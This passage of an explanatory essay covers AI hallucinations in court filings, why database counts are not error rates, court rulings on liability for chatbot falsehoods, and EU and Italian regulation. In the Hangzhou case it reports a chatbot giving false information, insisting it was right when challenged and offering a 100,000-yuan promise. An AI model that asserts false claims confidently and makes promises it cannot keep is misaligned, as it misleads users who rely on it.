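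The story spread around the world, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison hoped it would "inoculate" other lawyers. He called that hope naive when he wrote about a database of court decisions involving hallucinated material (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had started the database in April 2025. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

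Most of the cases in that total involve people representing themselves, who may have no access to a legal database and little idea how to use one (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). But enough involve lawyers that Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, analysed those cases separately. It looked at cases up to October 2025 and found that, where the court named the tool, half involved some version of ChatGPT. The lawyers in those cases had used a product that carries its own notice about mistakes, and the legal press had been full of warnings for up to two years.

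Judges now assume that lawyers know the risks of using AI. One judge, quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training. Yet lawyers keep filing briefs with AI errors, and the complaint in Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) is still that they cite cases without verifying them.

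A person can know that an AI system invents things, be able to check its output, face a penalty for not checking, and still not check. This fits the weak results from trials of disclaimers and extends them to people with their own reputations at stake. The warnings may still have helped, because a lawyer who remembered *Mata*, looked up a citation and deleted it would never appear in the database. Nobody knows how many lawyers did this, so the cases can't show how many failures the warnings prevented.

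The lawyer also bears only part of the harm from a mistake, as does the person who decides whether to check in the model by Huang and colleagues. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. Judge Linda Kevins of New York pointed out that the opposing party and the court also lose time and money.

Some courts have gone beyond warning users. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". This duty may change users' behaviour more effectively than a notice because it applies when they file and covers a definite list of citations. Researchers could in principle use the database to look for such an effect by comparing courts before and after a rule change, but only if judges kept recording the failures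 in the same way.

### Why the count is not an error rate

The database can't give the error rate relevant here because it contains neither the numerator nor the denominator. The denominator would be the number of filings that people prepared with AI, and no court records that number. As Naito's formula implies, if AI-assisted filings increased, the count of cases could rise even while the tools and their users improved.

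The numerator is incomplete too. Charlotin includes a case only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and, with some exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. This leaves out fabrications that were caught before filing, missed by the opposing lawyer or ignored by the judge. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. In Britain a barrister keeps a separate list, which Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, put at 100 cases in October, including some that are only suspected. The difference between the British and American figures probably reflects the number of lawsuits and the openness of court files as much as anyone's diligence.

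A running total can also only rise, even when new cases are falling. They fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If he is right, this is a rare sign that model-side correction works outside a test. Some of the decline may come from delay, however, since a decision enters the database only after someone finds it, and there has been less time to find decisions from the latest quarters.

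Measured rates give his explanation mixed support. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks each and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 got worse again, hallucinating 6.57% of its citations. Specialised legal research tools also make mistakes, at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library. Newer models may well do better, and lawyers may have moved to tools that check citations automatically.

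The Princeton figure gives some idea of what the database misses. If 6.57% of citations are false and the errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one false one. At that rate, fewer than 5,000 unchecked briefs would account for every case in the database. Either lawyers and litigants check most of what the free model gives them, or a great many false citations pass unnoticed, and the database count is compatible with both explanations.

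The type of error has also changed. Calvert quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. In HalluHard, web search shifted the models' errors in the same direction, towards kinds that are harder to spot. A fall in recorded cases could therefore mean fewer errors, or errors that judges are less likely to catch.

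### Two defendants who had warned and tried to be accurate

To decide who pays, a court must determine what the company should have done. Two courts gave credit for both warnings and work to improve accuracy.

The first case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, began in 2023 when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit over gun rights. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claim was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for libel.

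In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. First, it found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's reply as a statement of fact, because ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link he had given it and OpenAI had warned users generally that ChatGPT could be wrong. On the question of fault, the court noted both OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination and its extensive warnings, and found that Walters had not shown that a careful company would have done more. The court thought that holding OpenAI negligent merely for releasing a product it knew could make mistakes would amount to liability without fault.

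Walters also had no financial loss to claim. The court could have dismissed the case for that reason alone, so the ruling doesn't establish that a warning would protect a developer if a reader had believed the claim and repeated it. The warning was also an odd defence, because Walters was the person at risk and never saw it. It protected him only because Riehl was sceptical and had other information to check the claim against.

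The Hangzhou Internet Court decided the second case in December 2025. A user surnamed Liang had asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. It later admitted the mistake, and Liang sued the provider for 9,999 yuan.

The court held that a chatbot can't make a binding promise on its provider's behalf. It applied the ordinary rule that a defendant is liable only if at fault. A provider must warn users conspicuously and take the industry's usual measures to make answers more reliable, but it doesn't have to guarantee that every answer is accurate. This provider had placed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval to improve accuracy. The court found no fault, and no evidence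 that the false answer had affected any of Liang's decisions.

On this reasoning, a warning is necessary but not sufficient. The accuracy requirement is modest, though, because compliance depends on whether the provider used a common method, with no limit on errors. A provider could comply with a retrieval system that still gave many false answers, as long as its competitors used something similar.

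### Companies that had to answer for their chatbots

By contrast, Air Canada lost its dispute with Jake Moffatt. The airline argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.

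The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link in the chatbot's reply. The tribunal reasonably asked why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, or know which part to trust. Some experiments found that source links help people reject wrong answers, which is a reason for companies to provide them, but customers shouldn't be blamed for not opening them. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened one.

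DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a similar 2026 ruling by a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. Two doctors run a company that offers beauty treatments, and its chatbot allegedly told people that the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine, or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer organisation sued under unfair competition law. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, held the doctors responsible whatever data had gone into it, and prohibited the statements. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling may not be final.

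The consumer organisation sought an order to stop the statements, which German law grants without proof of fault. Careful work on the chatbot's accuracy would therefore have been no defence, though it might have prevented the false claims. DLA Piper reads the German and Canadian decisions as a sign that courts are "effectively" imposing strict liability, meaning liability regardless of care. That reading is slightly too strong for *Moffatt*, because the tribunal considered whether the airline had been careful.

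The Munich judgment on Google's AI Overviews also supports this side. According to The Decoder, the court treated the summaries as Google's own words, even though they described other people's businesses. The links to sources didn't excuse Google, because none of them supported the claim.

| Decision | Source of the false answer | What became of warnings and accuracy work | Did someone act on it? | Result |
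|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | General chatbot | Both counted for the developer | No | No liability |
| Hangzhou | General chatbot | The court required both, and the provider had done both | No proven effect | No liability |
| *Moffatt* | Airline's own chatbot | A link to the right rule was no defence; too little care over accuracy | Yes, bought tickets | Airline paid |
| Hamm | Beauty company's own chatbot | Responsible whatever the underlying data | Not needed for the order | Claims prohibited |

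The cases in the table differ in two ways that may matter more than whether the company gave a warning, so they don't show that warnings protect companies or that Air Canada lost because it had none. First, Moffatt spent money because of the answer, while Riehl and Liang both found out that theirs was false. Second, the airline and the doctors were speaking about their own business, which they knew better than any customer could. An airline can make sure its chatbot has one refund rule right much more easily than OpenAI can verify every claim about every person. The Munich case shows that this second difference isn't decisive.

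According to DLA Piper, no court in the United States seems to have decided a case like *Moffatt*. A 2025 California law already rules out Air Canada's main argument by barring defendants from claiming that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still argue about causation, foreseeability and the claimant's own share of the fault, so a company could still try to pay less by pointing to a warning that the customer ignored.

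### What regulators ask for

Regulators can ask for measures before anyone has suffered a loss. On 30 April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed investigations into three companies over the risk of hallucination. The companies were DeepSeek and Mistral, which develop language models, and Nova AI, which offers a single interface to several companies' chatbots. All three agreed to put a permanent disclaimer in Italian below the chat window and to tell people, before they register or pay, that answers may be unreliable and need checking.

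Only DeepSeek promised to invest in reducing hallucinations as well, though it said that current technology can't prevent them entirely. Nova AI may have made no such promise because it has little control over models that other companies build, but that can't explain why Mistral didn't make one. The authority's announcement sets no target for DeepSeek's error rate.

The commitments were voluntary, and the authority made no finding that any of the companies had broken the law. In two of the three cases, it accepted better information alone. This makes sense for an authority concerned with unfair commercial practices, since a buyer who knows about the risk can make a fairer choice. The warning before purchase might even lead some people to use the service less for important questions. But judging by the experiments, the permanent line under the chat window will probably make little difference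 to what people do with a particular answer.

The EU's AI Act puts the measures in a different order. Article 9(5) adapts the engineers' rule of remove, guard, warn to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, they must then add measures to control the risks they can't eliminate. Finally, they must supply information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable, so a provider can't skip the first step just because the third is cheaper.

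The information in the third step goes to "deployers", the organisations or people that use a system in their work. If a system helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to see first, the hospital receives the information, and the patient may never see it. Another article requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is close to the problem of overreliance, although being aware of it hasn't protected the lawyers.

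Most chatbots fall outside Article 9. The high-risk list covers certain uses in fields such as education, employment, essential services, policing and justice, and the Act separately covers AI safety components in products like machinery or medical devices. An airline's refund chatbot is in neither group. A tool that helps judges research and interpret the law can be high-risk, but the same tool sold to lawyers generally isn't. For ordinary chatbots, the main duty is to make clear that people are dealing with a machine. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner that told people only that they were dealing with a machine had no detectable effect.

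The Act originally applied the high-risk rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Under this timetable, no provider has to follow the order yet, and there is no record of whether it reduces harm.

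### Who pays and what would have helped

The decisions settle who bears a loss but don't show which measure would have prevented it. The tribunal made Air Canada pay for Moffatt's loss but had no reason to ask whether a prominent notice would have sent Moffatt to the right page, or how many other customers had received the same answer. The Georgia and Hangzhou courts credited companies for warnings without evidence that the warnings changed what users did, because the legal question was whether the companies had behaved reasonably.

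Liability can still affect future losses by changing companies' incentives. A company that must pay for every false answer its customers act on has a reason to find out what reduces them, whether a better model, a source link or an employee on the telephone. If a notice is enough to avoid paying, the company has a reason to add one and do nothing more, even if users ignore it. The Hangzhou test weakens this incentive by also requiring accuracy measures, and the Hamm decision removes it for statements a business makes about itself. Researchers would need error rates and customer losses from before and after a ruling to find out whether companies respond this way.

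Courts also see a skewed sample of mistakes. Riehl and Liang discovered theirs quickly, and Moffatt found out when the airline refused the refund. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that no refund exists, that person may never apply for one, and so has nothing to take to a tribunal.
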